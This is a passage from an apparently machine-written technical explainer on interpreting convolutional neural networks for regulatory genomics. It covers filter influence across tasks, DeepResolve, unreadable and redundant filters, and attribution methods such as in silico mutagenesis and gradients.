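| A | 3 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| C | 1 | −2 | 2 | 9 |

Filter A contributes to one task, while filter B contributes to all three. Filter C's effects are the same size as B's, but its effect on task 2 is negative. A single influence score based on the sum of squares would be 9 for each filter.

The table takes no more runs of the network than the single score, because each run produces the outputs for all tasks. For Basset it would have 300 filters × 164 tasks = 49,200 entries. Swapping two outputs swaps two columns of the table but leaves the logos unchanged. Opposite effects on different sequences can still cancel within an entry, but a second table showing average absolute changes would reveal them.

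### Basset's filters by cell type

*Basset* also kept the change for each cell type separate. It treated each filter's 164 changes as a profile and clustered filters with similar profiles. One cluster contained filters that matched the motifs of TP63, GRHL1 and the KLF family and helped predict accessibility in various epithelial cells, which line the surfaces of the body and its organs. Earlier experiments had linked these proteins to epithelial development.

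This is better evidence than a motif match alone. The match depends on the filter's logo, while the profile depends on its effect on the predictions, and both agree with what biologists know about the proteins. But the developers chose the epithelial cluster as an example and do not report how many other clusters agree with known biology. Filters without a match also had a range of cell preferences, so a profile can suggest where to look for a filter's biological role even when its logo does not.

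The profiles are changes in probability, which tend to be small in cell types where most predictions are close to 0. The share of accessible sites ranged from 4.1% in one cell type to 19.0% in another, so a filter could appear to prefer one cell type only because more of that cell type's DNA is accessible.

Another experiment suggests that many filters do not belong to any one cell type. Basset was trained on 149 cell types and then adapted separately to each of the remaining 15. Each adaptation replaced the output layer and made a single training pass through the new data. For 14 of the 15, the adapted network was about as accurate as one trained on all 164 cell types together. The network probably already contained most of what the new cell types required, although the extra pass could also have adjusted the filters. The exception was a type of kidney epithelial cell, which benefited from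 training alongside many similar cell types.

### Searching for what a class favours

Nullification measures a filter's effect on a chosen set of sequences. Another approach is to search for the pattern of activity that produces the highest output for a class. *Predicting gene regulatory regions with a convolutional neural network* (2020) does this with artificial DNA. The network's first-layer filters matched the motifs of CTCF, SOX9, OCT4 and KLF4, among others, but this gave only a general list, not one for each cell type. To find the features of one type of mouse embryonic stem cell, the researchers adjusted a sequence until it strongly activated that cell type's output.

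Liu, Zeng and Gifford (2019), in *Visualizing complex feature interactions and feature sharing in genomic deep neural networks*, moved this search from the DNA to the feature maps. Their method, DeepResolve, keeps the trained weights fixed and treats the feature maps H of a chosen layer as numbers that it can change freely. It starts from random numbers and uses gradient ascent, which repeatedly changes them in the direction that most increases

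S(c, H) − λ ‖H‖²

Here S(c, H) is the output for class c before the sigmoid or softmax, ‖H‖² is the sum of the squares of all the numbers in H, and λ controls a penalty that stops these numbers from growing without limit. DeepResolve then averages each feature map over its positions, which gives one number per filter. These averages form the importance vector for the class. ReLU never outputs a negative number, but DeepResolve allows negative numbers in H so that it can distinguish filters that count against the class from filters that don't matter.

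In an additive network, the result has a simple formula. If the output is v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + … + vₙhₙ, the objective is highest where its slope in every direction is zero. This requires vₖ − 2λhₖ = 0, so

hₖ = vₖ / (2λ)

With output weights of 3, −1 and 0 and λ = 0.5, DeepResolve's importance vector is 3, −1, 0, which matches the output weights. Changing λ only rescales the vector. For their nonlinear networks, Liu and colleagues report that varying λ from 0.3 to 2.8 did not substantially change the ranking of the filters.

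Multiplying a ReLU filter by a positive factor and dividing its outgoing weights by the same factor leaves every prediction unchanged, but under this formula it changes the filter's importance in every class. The ranking of different filters within a class is therefore partly arbitrary. In the additive case, comparing the same filter across classes is safer, because rescaling multiplies all its importance values by the same factor.

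### Filters that count in opposite directions

One run of gradient ascent finds only one way to produce a high output, but a class may have several. To test this, Liu and colleagues generated 100,000 sequences containing patterns chosen from CAGGTC, CGCTTG and GCTCAT. A sequence was positive if it contained CAGGTC and exactly one of the other two, which combines an AND with an exclusive OR. They added 20,000 random sequences as more negatives. Their network had one convolutional layer with 32 filters of length 8, followed by a fully connected layer of 64 units, and reached an AU-ROC of 0.985.

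They ran DeepResolve ten times from random starting points. The filters for CGCTTG and GCTCAT tended to have opposite signs, and which of them was positive varied between runs. The filters for CAGGTC, which every positive sequence must contain, were consistently positive. DeepResolve detects this difference from the variance of each filter's importance across the runs. A plain average would mislead, since a filter that scores 2 in five runs and −2 in the other five averages 0, so DeepResolve averages only the positive results for filters whose sign changes.

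Liu and colleagues compared this with three attribution methods, which work on one sequence at a time. They used a correctly classified negative sequence that contained all three patterns. Each method gave the three patterns scores of the same sign, which made the exclusive OR look like an AND.

DeepResolve only partly shows how features combine, though. It labels a filter "additive" if its runs agree, and this includes filters in AND and OR rules, even though the effects of two motifs do not add up under either rule. In an earlier workshop paper, *Visualizing Feature Maps in Deep Neural Networks using DeepResolve*, Liu and Gifford (2017) trained a network with two classes that required both of two patterns and two that required either. The importance vectors for AND and OR looked much the same. They explain that even under an OR rule, the network's output is higher when more of both patterns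 is present.

### Four classes that share 32 filters

Liu and colleagues then tested whether DeepResolve could assign shared filters to classes. Class 1 contained GATA and CAGATG, class 2 contained TCAT and CAGATG, class 3 contained GATA and TCAT, and class 4 contained only CGCTTG. The data were multi-class, with one label per sequence, but the network had a separate sigmoid for each of its four outputs. All four outputs used the same 32 first-layer filters and reached AU-ROCs between 0.967 and 0.994.

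The labels imply the following signs for a filter that detects each pattern:

| Pattern | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GATA | + | − | + | − |
| TCAT | − | + | + | − |
| CAGATG | + | + | − | − |
| CGCTTG | − | − | − | + |

A filter can have negative importance for a class because a pattern that belongs to other classes is evidence against that class. DeepResolve gave the highest positive importance in each class to filters for the correct patterns, and strongly negative importance to filters for patterns of competing classes. Liu and colleagues call this a process of elimination.

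Elimination can also leave a class with no first-layer logo that shows its pattern. The network could recognise class 4 without learning CGCTTG, the only pattern that defines it, since any sequence that lacks the other three patterns must belong to class 4. Liu and Gifford call such a network "lazy" and suggest adding random negative sequences that contain none of the four patterns. The absence of the other three patterns would then no longer be enough to identify class 4.

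A network trained on Koo and Eddy's human data could learn the same shortcut. They kept only sequences bound by at least one of 12 proteins, so a sequence that eleven of them do not bind must be bound by the twelfth. Motifs for the eleven may therefore be evidence against binding by the twelfth, even if they have no biological effect on it.

Negative importance also makes related classes look unrelated. Suppose each of the four patterns has one filter, the signs in the table stand for 1 and −1, and the other 28 filters have an importance of 0. The correlation between the importance vectors of classes 1 and 2 is then 0, although they share CAGATG. Replacing the negative entries with 0 raises the correlation to 0.47. Liu and colleagues therefore measure the similarity of two classes from positive importance alone. In their experiment, this gave higher similarities for the three pairs of classes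 that shared a pattern. Comparing the output weights gave strongly negative similarities for two of those pairs.

### DeepResolve on real genomic data

Liu and colleagues trained a separate network on each of 422 binding experiments. Each network had 16 filters of length 25 and max-pooling over the whole sequence. The filter that DeepResolve ranked highest matched the protein's known motif in 407 of the 422 networks (p < 0.05). DeepLIFT, an attribution method, found a match in 418. DeepResolve did nearly as well without using any sequences, but the task was easy because every positive sequence had the known motif at its centre, and pooling over the whole sequence encourages filters to learn whole motifs.

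Of the 1,688 filters in the top quarter of the rankings, 67 were weakly active on positive sequences and did not resemble the known motif. Liu and colleagues consider these artefacts. High importance means that the later layers would respond strongly if the filter were active, but DeepResolve does not check how often real DNA activates it.

The multi-task test used DeepSEA, whose 919 outputs cover DNA accessibility, protein binding and histone marks in many cell types. Liu and colleagues analysed the feature maps of the second convolutional layer, so their results do not directly show which first-layer filters belong to which classes. Each of that layer's 480 filters responds to 51 consecutive DNA letters, and 218 of the filters matched known motifs. One filter detected three neighbouring motifs, and another detected either the REST motif or its reverse complement.

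Clustering the 919 outputs by positive importance grouped many outputs for the same protein in different cell types. It also grouped outputs for proteins known to work together, such as c-Fos and JunD, even though the labels for this pair were not strongly correlated. This suggests that two tasks can share features even when their labels are not often true together. The biological support is weaker than it appears, because researchers can find some known relation between many pairs of proteins after seeing which ones cluster.

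Liu and colleagues also found more similarities between classes in layers closer to the input. First-layer features are simple enough to be useful for many tasks, so a first-layer filter will often serve a large group of classes.

### When labels occur together

A filter can help predict a task even when its motif has no direct connection to it. Suppose protein B binds 10% of the sequences overall but 60% of those that protein A binds. If nothing else is known, a filter that reliably detects binding by A raises the best estimate for B from 10% to 60%, even if B never touches A's motif. The table of filters against tasks would correctly show that the network uses this filter for B, but it would be wrong to take this as evidence that B recognises the motif.

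If two tasks have identical labels, the same output weights are best for both, and no filter is more useful for one task than for the other. SMC3 and RAD21, two parts of the protein complex cohesin, come close to this because their labels in DeepSEA's data are strongly correlated.

Koo and Eddy's planted motifs largely avoid the problem. If a sequence is equally likely to contain any number of motifs from one to five, a given motif appears in about 22% of all sequences and in about 21% of those that contain another given motif. The presence of one motif is therefore almost no help in predicting the others, unlike in real binding data.

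Sequences that A binds and B does not can show whether a network relies too much on A's motif to predict binding by B. If the network predicts binding by B in most of them, it probably does. Training a separate network for B does not solve the problem, because that network could also learn to use A's motif, although this is easier in a multi-task network, where task A has already produced the filter. Inserting A's motif into random DNA would not help either, because it would raise the output for B in both the separate and the multi-task network.

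### What larger multi-task networks share

Sharing can also keep a network from learning enough about what distinguishes its tasks. Nagai, Murphy and colleagues (2026) explain in *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics* that regulatory features common to many cell types can dominate the training error, so the network may neglect the features that distinguish cell types, especially closely related ones.

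The most detailed evidence comes from *Current genomic deep learning models display decreased performance* (Kathail, Shuai and colleagues, 2024), which examined Enformer, a network with 5,313 outputs. The median correlation between Enformer's predictions and the measured accessibility was 0.76 in regions that are accessible in most cell types, but 0.10 in the regions most specific to particular cell types.

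Kathail and colleagues also trained their own networks, based on an updated version of Basset, on 10 kidney cell types and 25 immune cell types. In regions specific to certain cell types, the multi-task networks' predictions for different cell types were much more alike than the measurements were. Training a separate network for each cell type improved accuracy in these regions, and so did giving the multi-task network up to eight times as many weights. The largest version usually did about as well as the separate networks. The size of the original network was therefore probably a bigger obstacle than the sharing between cell types.

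They then inserted known motifs into 1,000 shuffled sequences and measured the change in predicted accessibility for each cell type. The result is a table like the one above, with motifs in place of filters. The SPI1 motif had a weak effect across all the immune cell types in the original multi-task network. In the separate networks and the larger multi-task network, its effect was specific to myeloid cells, a group of white blood cells in which SPI1 is known to be active. The SRF motif had no effect in any kidney cell type in the original network, but in the separate networks it affected only stromal (connective-tissue) cells, which agrees with earlier research. Two networks could both have a clear SPI1 logo in their first layer and still differ in this way.

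Sharing can help when the tasks are closely related. *Omni-DNA* (2025) fine-tuned one DNA language model on ten histone-mark tasks. The model outperformed the best single-task models on four tasks and came second on five. *Genomic language model for predicting enhancers and their allele-specific activity* (2026) trained separate models for enhancers in four cell types, with accuracies between 89.8% and 91.4%. It interprets these results, together with the good performance of a general model, as a sign that enhancers have both shared and cell-type-specific features. The accuracies alone cannot establish this, because four models could do equally well using the same features.

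Even a large difference between two columns of the table may have a technical cause. *Context-aware sequence-to-function model of human gene regulation* (2026) points out that when every experiment has its own output, the final layer's weights can absorb batch effects, which are differences in how laboratories prepared or measured their samples. A filter could then appear to matter more in one cell type than another only because the experiments were done differently. Researchers can check for this by comparing the columns for repeated experiments on the same cell type, which should be nearly identical if the differences between cell types are real.

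## Filters that show nothing recognisable

When researchers compare first-layer filters with a motif database, many usually match nothing, including more than half of those in Basset. Koo and Eddy note that earlier studies explained unmatched filters as either fragments of known motifs or new motifs missing from the database. There are at least three other explanations. Training may never have shaped the filter, the filter may respond to several unrelated patterns, or it may correct the output of other filters without detecting anything relevant itself. The pictures can look alike in all five cases, so researchers need other observations to tell the cases apart.

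| Why the picture is unreadable | Observation that would support this |
|---|---|
| Training never shaped the filter | Its weights are still close to their random starting values, and its pattern doesn't recur in retrained networks |
| It holds part of a motif | The second-layer filters that rely on it respond to the whole motif |
| It responds to several patterns | The input pieces that activate it fall into distinct groups |
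| It holds a real pattern missing from the database | The pattern recurs in retrained networks, affects the predictions and coincides with binding sites found in a separate experiment |
| It cancels noise | Its output is unrelated to the correct answer, but removing it makes the predictions worse |

### Surplus filters

Koo and Eddy found filters that matched no planted motif when they gave CNN-25 more first-layer filters than the planted-motif task required. As they raised the number of filters from 30 to 60, 90 and 120, the share that matched a planted motif fell from 98.0% to 96.0%, 90.9% and 88.7%. The number of matching filters rose from about 29 to about 106, but the number of non-matching filters also rose, from fewer than one per network to nearly 14. The extra filters did not improve accuracy, as the AU-ROC was 0.973 with 30 filters and 0.963 with 120.

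One proposed explanation for the surplus of unrecognisable filters is that training starts from random weights. Some filters happen to start close to a useful pattern and learn it first. Once these filters detect the motifs, the gradients approach zero and the remaining filters stop changing before they learn a motif. This explanation fits the match counts, but a direct test would compare each filter's final weights with its starting weights.

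An unfinished filter still produces a logo, because even random weights fit some pieces of DNA better than others. That logo may resemble a real motif by chance. In the network with 120 filters, five or six of the 14 filters without a planted motif matched another motif in JASPAR.

An unfinished filter can also pass activity to the next layer. Koo and Eddy's network applies batch normalisation before the ReLU. By default, this normalisation gives a filter with random weights about the same spread of scores as a trained one, so the later layers have to learn to give that filter little weight.

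### Dead and dominant filters in an image network

A dead filter has a feature map of all zeros for every input. Because the slope of ReLU is zero for negative scores, a filter whose score is always negative receives no gradient and usually cannot recover. Researchers can determine with certainty whether a filter is dead on a given dataset by checking whether it is ever active.

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used pictures of AlexNet's features to look for faults in its design. *How convolutional neural network see the world* (2018), a survey of visualisation methods, describes some of the first-layer filters as dead and plain grey, and suggests that the cause could be the large stride (the number of pixels the filter moves at each step). Zeiler and Fergus reduced both the filter size and the stride, and the first-layer patterns became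 more distinctive. The grey pictures were useful evidence about the network's design, even though they showed no feature of the photographs.

Zeiler and Fergus also found that a few first-layer filters could dominate the rest, and they limited the size of the weights to prevent this. If one filter has weights fifty times larger than the others and all the pictures share one brightness scale, the other filters can look grey and dead even if they contain clear edges. Rescaling each picture separately shows whether a grey filter has a pattern, but that pattern may still be the random one the filter had before training.

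### Filters that respond to several patterns

A filter can look vague because it responds to more than one pattern. Suppose we give the toy GTG filter weights of 2 for G and C in the first and third columns, 2 for T and A in the second, and −1 everywhere else. GTG and CAC now both get the top score of 6. So do six other words, including GAG and CTC, because the filter scores each column separately and adds the results.

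If the test sequences contain GTG and CAC equally often, but none of the other six words that fit the pattern "G or C, then A or T, then G or C", each column of the logo has two letters with shares of 0.5 and a total height of 1 bit. The logo would look the same if all eight words were equally common, because it doesn't show which letters occur together. Researchers can recover that information by grouping similar pieces of DNA and drawing a separate logo for each group.

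Later layers can distinguish patterns by combining filters that are hard to read on their own. Suppose filter P responds to GTG and CAC, and filter Q responds to GTG and TAT. GTG then activates both filters, CAC activates only P, and TAT activates only Q, so the two filters together distinguish all three patterns.

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to find such combinations. If x is the list of outputs of a layer's filters at one position, the autoencoder approximates it as

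x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

where b is a constant list, dᵢ is a fixed combination of filters, and fᵢ(x) is the activity of feature i. Training reduces the error of this approximation plus a penalty on the total activity of the features, so that only a few features are active at once.

In the example, if an active filter outputs 1, GTG produces x = (1, 1). The autoencoder could represent this as the CAC feature (1, 0) plus the TAT feature (0, 1), with a total activity of 2. A separate GTG feature of length 1 in the direction (1, 1) needs an activity of only √2, about 1.41. The penalty therefore favours the GTG feature, which is the more readable description.

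In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers of InceptionV1, including the first. The first layer's autoencoder had twice as many features as the layer has filters. Gorton sampled activity from ten positions in each training image and trained on 5 billion samples.

For example, Olah and colleagues had been unable to categorise one neuron in the second layer. The autoencoder split it into features for brightness gradients at various orientations, colour contrasts and complex striped patterns. The neuron had looked meaningless because it contributed to several features, each of which was readable.

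The result can depend on the strength of the penalty. A neuron in mixed3b responds to curves in two very different orientations, and the autoencoder split it into two single-curve features and one double-curve feature. Gorton suspected that the double-curve feature was a failure of the method and trained two more autoencoders with stronger penalties. As the penalty increased, the double-curve feature weakened and the single-curve features strengthened. This supports the suspicion, and it means that a researcher who used only one setting could have counted a feature that the method had created.

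Gorton checked features against images that activated them weakly and moderately as well as strongly, which reduces the risk of naming a feature after its most striking examples. But Gorton calls the work a very early report and presents selected examples, so the results do not show what share of unreadable filters a sparse autoencoder can explain. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) gives examples of features spread across more than one layer, which an autoencoder trained only on the first layer would miss.

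### Filters that cancel noise

A filter can be useful even if it detects nothing related to the answer. The argument comes from brain imaging, where researchers train linear models to extract a signal from many measurements. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, warn against treating the weights of such a model as a map of where the signal is. In the simplest case, one input contains the signal s plus noise n, and another contains only the noise:

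x₁ = s + n

x₂ = n

Suppose a filter has two inputs, x₁ = s + n and x₂ = n, where s is the signal and n is noise. The weights (1, −1) recover the signal exactly, because x₁ − x₂ = s. Both weights have the same magnitude, although x₂ contains no signal. If x₁ were s + 5n, the correct weights would be (1, −5), and x₂ would have the weight with the larger magnitude.

A reader could also wrongly conclude from a weight of 0 that an input contains no signal. Suppose we add a third input, x₃ = s + m, where m is a different source of noise. The best weight for x₃ is 0, even though x₃ contains the signal, because x₁ − x₂ already equals s.

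Haufe and colleagues therefore convert the weights into an activation pattern, which for a single output is proportional to the covariance between each input and the output. If s and n are independent and s has a variance of 1, the output has a covariance of 1 with x₁ and 0 with x₂, so the activation pattern is (1, 0). This shows that only x₁ contains the signal. The method is still used. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*, a study of connections within the brain, applies it and explains why with almost the same example.

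However, the activation pattern does not show which inputs the model needs. Suppose n has a mean of 0 and a variance of 4. With both inputs, the output correlates perfectly with the signal. Replacing x₂ with its mean turns the output into s + n, and the correlation falls to 1/√5 (about 0.45). Nullification therefore shows that the model needs x₂, even though the activation pattern shows that x₂ is unrelated to the signal. Together, these results are the evidence for noise cancelling.

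Haufe and colleagues' result applies to linear models. A first-layer filter is linear before its activation function, but the later layers are nonlinear, so a filter in a deep network that has zero covariance with the output is not necessarily just cancelling noise. A filter involved in an exclusive-OR rule, for example, can also have zero covariance with the output. The linear case shows only that noise cancelling is possible.

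In a genomic network, a filter for a motif rich in G and C may also give fairly high scores to any stretch of DNA rich in those letters. Another filter could measure the local share of G and C, and the next layer could subtract its output from that of the motif filter. The second filter's logo would show a faint preference for G and C but no motif. Some of Basset's influential composition filters may do this, but they may also be useful by themselves if composition helps predict accessibility.

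### Testing unreadable filters in AI-TAC

Koo and Eddy suggest that a network may give little weight to some filters with unreadable pictures, but they leave measuring this to future research. Maslova, Ramirez and colleagues (2020) provide evidence in *Deep learning of immune cell differentiation*. They studied AI-TAC, a network that predicts the accessibility of 251-letter stretches of DNA in 81 types of mouse immune cell. The first of its three convolutional layers has 300 filters of length 19. Maslova and colleagues scored each filter by its information content, influence and reproducibility.

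Information content is the total height of the filter's logo, added up over all its columns. Maslova (2020), in *Understanding gene regulatory mechanisms of mouse immune cells*, a thesis on the same network, gives the definitions of the other two scores. To measure influence, Maslova replaced the filter's output with its average and calculated

influence(k) = average over sequences of ( r − r(k) )²

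where r is the correlation between predicted and measured accessibility across the 81 cell types, and r(k) is the same correlation without filter k. To measure reproducibility, Maslova trained ten more networks, each on a different random 90% of the data, and counted how many contained a filter with a matching motif.

The three scores tended to agree. One group of filters had high information content and influence, recurred in nearly every network, and typically showed motifs of 8 to 12 letters. Another group scored low on all three and showed only a few scattered letters or a less focused pattern. Of the 300 filters, 99 recurred in at least eight of the ten additional networks. Of those 99, 76 matched a known motif, compared with 25 of the other 201. The exact numbers are uncertain, because one experiment in the thesis reports 61 matching filters in total at the same threshold, while the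 paper reports 101.

To test whether a network needed the 201 less reproducible filters, Maslova removed them, froze the other 99, and trained the later layers for up to ten more passes through the data. Average accuracy remained almost as high as with all 300 filters. Random subsets of filters did considerably worse, so the choice of filters mattered. Smaller selected subsets also came close to the full network, including the 70 filters that recurred in all ten additional networks and the 61 that matched a known motif.

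This supports Koo and Eddy's suggestion, but it does not prove that AI-TAC itself ignored the other filters. After the removal, the later layers could have learned to get the same information from the remaining filters. The experiment therefore shows that most of the unreadable filters are replaceable. To find out how much the original network used them, a researcher would have to nullify all 201 together and leave the network's other weights unchanged.

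The single-filter influence scores do measure the original network, but only on part of the data. Maslova calculated them from 51,732 of the 327,927 sequences, those for which AI-TAC's predictions had a correlation above 0.75 with the measurements. A filter that AI-TAC used mainly for the other sequences could therefore get a low score.

Redundancy can also lower the scores. When Maslova nullified pairs drawn from 40 of the most important filters, pairs with similar motifs usually had a larger joint influence than the sum of their separate influences. Maslova concludes that these filters probably serve the same purpose, so nullifying one at a time underestimates their influence. However, squaring alone can make the joint influence larger than the sum, as in Ni and Su's test of filter pairs.

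Reproducibility has a different weakness, because it depends on Tomtom matching the patterns in two logos. A filter for the overall share of G and C might develop in every network but have a logo too faint to match. Such a filter could still help predict accessibility. In one control experiment by Maslova and colleagues, a network trained on shuffled DNA sequences predicted accessibility slightly better than networks trained on two other kinds of scrambled data. They attribute this to the share of G and C, which shuffling preserves. They also acknowledge that some of the poorly reproducible filters may hold real regulatory patterns that conventional alignment methods cannot detect.

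Evidence from other networks gives less support to Koo and Eddy's suggestion. Basset had influential filters that matched no protein, and Ni and Su found that matched and unmatched filters had about the same influence. An unreadable filter in AI-TAC is probably less important than a readable one, but researchers can't assume this about another network without measuring its filters' influence.

### Patterns missing from the database

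Of AI-TAC's 99 reproducible filters, 23 matched no known motif. Some had short patterns that may be half of a binding site. Others had longer, more complex patterns. One of these, filter 9, had a relatively high influence and tended to influence the same sequences as the filters for the proteins NF-κB, Runx and Ets. Maslova and colleagues suggest that such patterns may be unrecognised binding sites.

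Filter 9's pattern recurs across networks, so it is unlikely to be left over from the random starting weights, and the filter's influence shows that AI-TAC uses it. But neither observation proves that a protein binds the pattern. All the networks were trained on measurements made with the same technique, so a systematic error in that technique could also produce an influential pattern that recurs in every network.

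A separate binding experiment can help check a filter's match to a known motif. Maslova and colleagues did this for three filters that matched the motif of Pax5, a protein important in B cells. They compared the 500 sequences that each filter influenced most with sites where ChIP-seq experiments had located Pax5. For each filter, between 62% and 83% of the sequences contained such a site.

This check is harder for an unmatched filter because the researcher doesn't know which protein to test, and even a large overlap may lead them to the wrong one. Sequences influenced by AI-TAC's filter for Ebf1 also contained a high proportion of Pax5 sites, because the two proteins work together in B cells. A researcher who had not recognised the Ebf1 motif could easily have assigned the filter to Pax5.

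The training data may also determine which patterns a network learns. *Refining sequence-to-activity models by increasing model resolution* describes bpAI-TAC, a successor to AI-TAC that learns from both each region's overall accessibility and the distribution of accessibility measurements within it. In a comparison of attribution scores from versions trained with and without this extra detail, new motifs with strong effects appeared only when it was included. A few of AI-TAC's vague filters may be blurred versions of such motifs, but comparing attribution scores does not test this.

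### Networks made from random filters

Some image networks can predict accurately even if all their filters are random. In *The Power of Linear Combinations*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2023) gave image networks random filters and never trained those filters. They trained everything else, including 1 × 1 convolutions, which compute weighted sums of the feature maps at each position.

These sums can turn random filters into useful ones. If w₁ and w₂ are the weights of two filters and v₁ and v₂ are the weights that combine their outputs, then

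v₁(w₁ · x) + v₂(w₂ · x) = (v₁w₁ + v₂w₂) · x

For example, two arbitrary filters might have weights (1, 2) and (3, 1). Multiplying the first filter's output by −0.8 and the second's by 0.6, then adding the results, gives the same output as a single filter with weights (1, −1). This is the noise-cancelling filter from the earlier example, although neither original filter resembles it.

Gavrikov and Keuper tested this on ImageNet with an 18-layer network. They added a 1 × 1 convolution directly after each layer of larger (spatial) filters, so every combined output could draw on all the spatial filters in that layer. They then increased the number of spatial filters while keeping the number of combined outputs the same, and compared frozen random filters with trained ones:

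| Ratio of spatial filters to combined outputs in each layer | Accuracy with frozen random filters | Accuracy with trained filters |
|---|---|---|
| No added combinations | 37.85% | 72.60% |
| 1 | 61.28% | 71.82% |
| 8 | 71.30% | 71.88% |
| 64 | 72.46% | 71.94% |

At a ratio of 64, the network with random filters was almost as accurate as the ordinary trained network (72.46% versus 72.60%). Each figure comes from a single training run, so the difference means little. On CIFAR-10, a smaller network with random filters and a ratio of 128 averaged 91.89% over at least four runs, compared with 91.60% for the ordinary trained network.

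Some standard networks already have 1 × 1 convolutions after their larger filters, which combine the filters' outputs. On CIFAR-10, freezing random filters in networks of this kind reduced accuracy by only 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points, compared with at least 16 points in networks without 1 × 1 convolutions.

The first-layer filters of these frozen networks are random noise and look like it, but the networks would fail without them. Patterns appear only after the network combines the filters. Gavrikov and Keuper measured how varied the combined first-layer filters were and found that they became less random as the number of combinations increased. If the next operation is a plain weighted sum, researchers should draw the combined filters as well as the original ones.

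This evidence applies less directly to genomic networks. Gavrikov and Keuper froze the larger filters in every layer, so they did not isolate the role of the first layer. They tested only image classification and mainly used filters of 3 × 3 pixels. When filters were larger than this, random ones needed more combinations to perform as well as trained ones. A DNA filter of length 19 has 76 weights, compared with 9 weights per input channel for a 3 × 3 filter. Genomic networks also usually place ReLU and max-pooling between the first two layers, so the second layer cannot add up the filters exactly as in the formula.

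AI-TAC's filters do not seem to be interchangeable in this way, because random subsets performed worse than subsets of reproducible filters. The two results are compatible because training gave AI-TAC some filters that detect useful patterns, so its later layers could work without most of the others. The frozen networks had no such filters and had to build useful ones from random weights.

### Which filters researchers may ignore

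Researchers can safely ignore a filter that is inactive on all the inputs they want to explain. An unreadable picture or a failed database search is not enough reason to ignore any other filter. A low influence score is better evidence that a single filter can be ignored, but it is not enough to dismiss a large group of filters.

Suppose a network has 200 unreadable filters, and removing any one of them lowers a prediction by 0.001. The squared change is 0.000001, so each filter appears unimportant. If their effects add up, however, removing all 200 lowers the prediction by 0.2, and the squared change is 0.04, which is 40,000 times that for one filter.

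A better test is to replace the outputs of all the unreadable filters together, first with zero and then with their means, without retraining the network. Researchers can then compare the predictions before and after each replacement on sequences that the network has not seen. They should check the largest changes as well as the average, since a filter for a rare motif may matter in only a few sequences. If the predictions hardly change under either replacement, researchers can leave these filters out of an explanation of that network's behaviour on those sequences.

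If removing the filters makes the predictions worse, but retraining the later layers restores accuracy, the task does not require those filters. The original network still used them, so an explanation of its predictions has to include them. If accuracy does not recover, the filters probably supply information that the remaining ones cannot replace.

A biologist looking for new binding sites needs a different test, because a filter can detect a real motif even if the network doesn't need that filter. Another filter may detect the same motif, or a different motif may be enough for the prediction. An unmatched pattern that recurs in several independently trained networks is therefore worth investigating, even if removing its filter barely affects accuracy. A pattern that appears in only one network is a much weaker candidate, since it may come from the random starting weights.

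## Attribution scores and global importance tests

Researchers can also study a network's predictions without identifying what each filter responds to. Attribution methods score each element of one input by its contribution to one chosen output, such as the predicted probability that SRF binds a particular DNA sequence. The score depends on every layer between the input and that output, so an attribution map can show a motif that CNN-1 assembles in its second layer and that appears in none of its first-layer logos. The scores are also specific to the chosen class. Swapping a network's SRF and MEF2A outputs swaps the attribution maps for the two proteins but leaves the first-layer logos unchanged.

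### Changing one letter at a time

In silico mutagenesis is the simplest of these methods. A researcher replaces one letter of a sequence, runs the network again and records how much the chosen output changes, then does the same for every other possible replacement. If f is the output, x is the sequence and x(i→n) is the same sequence with nucleotide n at position i, the score is

Δ(i, n) = f( x(i→n) ) − f(x)

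The scores fill a table with four rows and one column per position, where the score for the original letter is always zero. A sequence of 200 letters needs 600 altered copies. *Global importance analysis* (Koo, Majdandzic and colleagues, 2021) draws the table as a logo of the original sequence. Each letter's height is the square root of the sum of the squared scores at its position. If the three replacements for a letter change the output by −0.2, −0.2 and −0.1, its height is √0.09 = 0.3. Squaring removes the sign, so the logo does not show whether the letter raises or lowers the output.

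In the toy network, the number a is 1 if a sequence contains GTG and 0 otherwise. If the sequence has one GTG, replacing any of those three letters lowers a to 0, and no other replacement changes a, so the logo shows only GTG. If the sequence has two separate copies of GTG, no single replacement changes a, because at least one copy always remains. Every score is then zero and the logo is blank, even though a depends only on GTG.

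Changing two letters at a time would reveal the hidden copies, but a 200-letter sequence has 179,100 possible double replacements and about 35 million triple ones. Liu and colleagues criticise mutagenesis because it shows what individual letters contribute but misses interactions between them. Duplicates are less of a problem in networks that add up the evidence from several binding sites, because losing one site still lowers the output.

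### Gradients

A gradient gives the slope of the output for a very small change in each input number. One backward pass calculates all the slopes for a sequence and takes much less computation than testing hundreds of mutations. However, a letter of DNA can only be replaced completely, and the slope at one point may be a poor guide to the effect of that replacement.

With a bias of −5, the toy GTG filter outputs 0 for a piece with one wrong letter. ReLU is flat there, so the gradient is 0 for every letter, which suggests that no letter matters. In silico mutagenesis would find the one replacement that raises the output to 1.

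Wang and colleagues also warn about saturation, in which a response has levelled off and its slope is close to zero. This can happen in the toy OR network, whose output is a + b − r, where a and b indicate GTG and CAC and r = ReLU(a + b − 1). When both motifs are present, a small increase in either a or b raises r by the same amount, and the two changes cancel. The slope is therefore zero for both motifs, although removing both would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

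Gradients are also noisy, and Nagai and colleagues give two reasons. Training optimises prediction accuracy but does not require the output to vary smoothly between similar sequences, so gradients can be erratic even in an accurate network. Gradients also include the effect of changes that are impossible in one-hot DNA, such as raising all four entries of a column together.

For example, adding 1 to every weight of the toy GTG filter and lowering its bias by 3 changes none of its scores for DNA. Yet when the filter is active, the slope for G in the first column rises from 2 to 3. Subtracting the average of the column's four slopes removes this difference, since 2 − (−0.25) and 3 − 0.75 both equal 2.25. Nagai and colleagues mention statistical corrections for this kind of noise, but subtracting an average does not make an erratic network smoother.

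### Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT

Integrated gradients deals with saturation by averaging the slopes along a path. The path starts at a reference input x′, which stands for the absence of a signal, and leads in a straight line to the actual input x. The score of input number i is

IG(i) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f( x′ + α(x − x′) ) / ∂xᵢ dα

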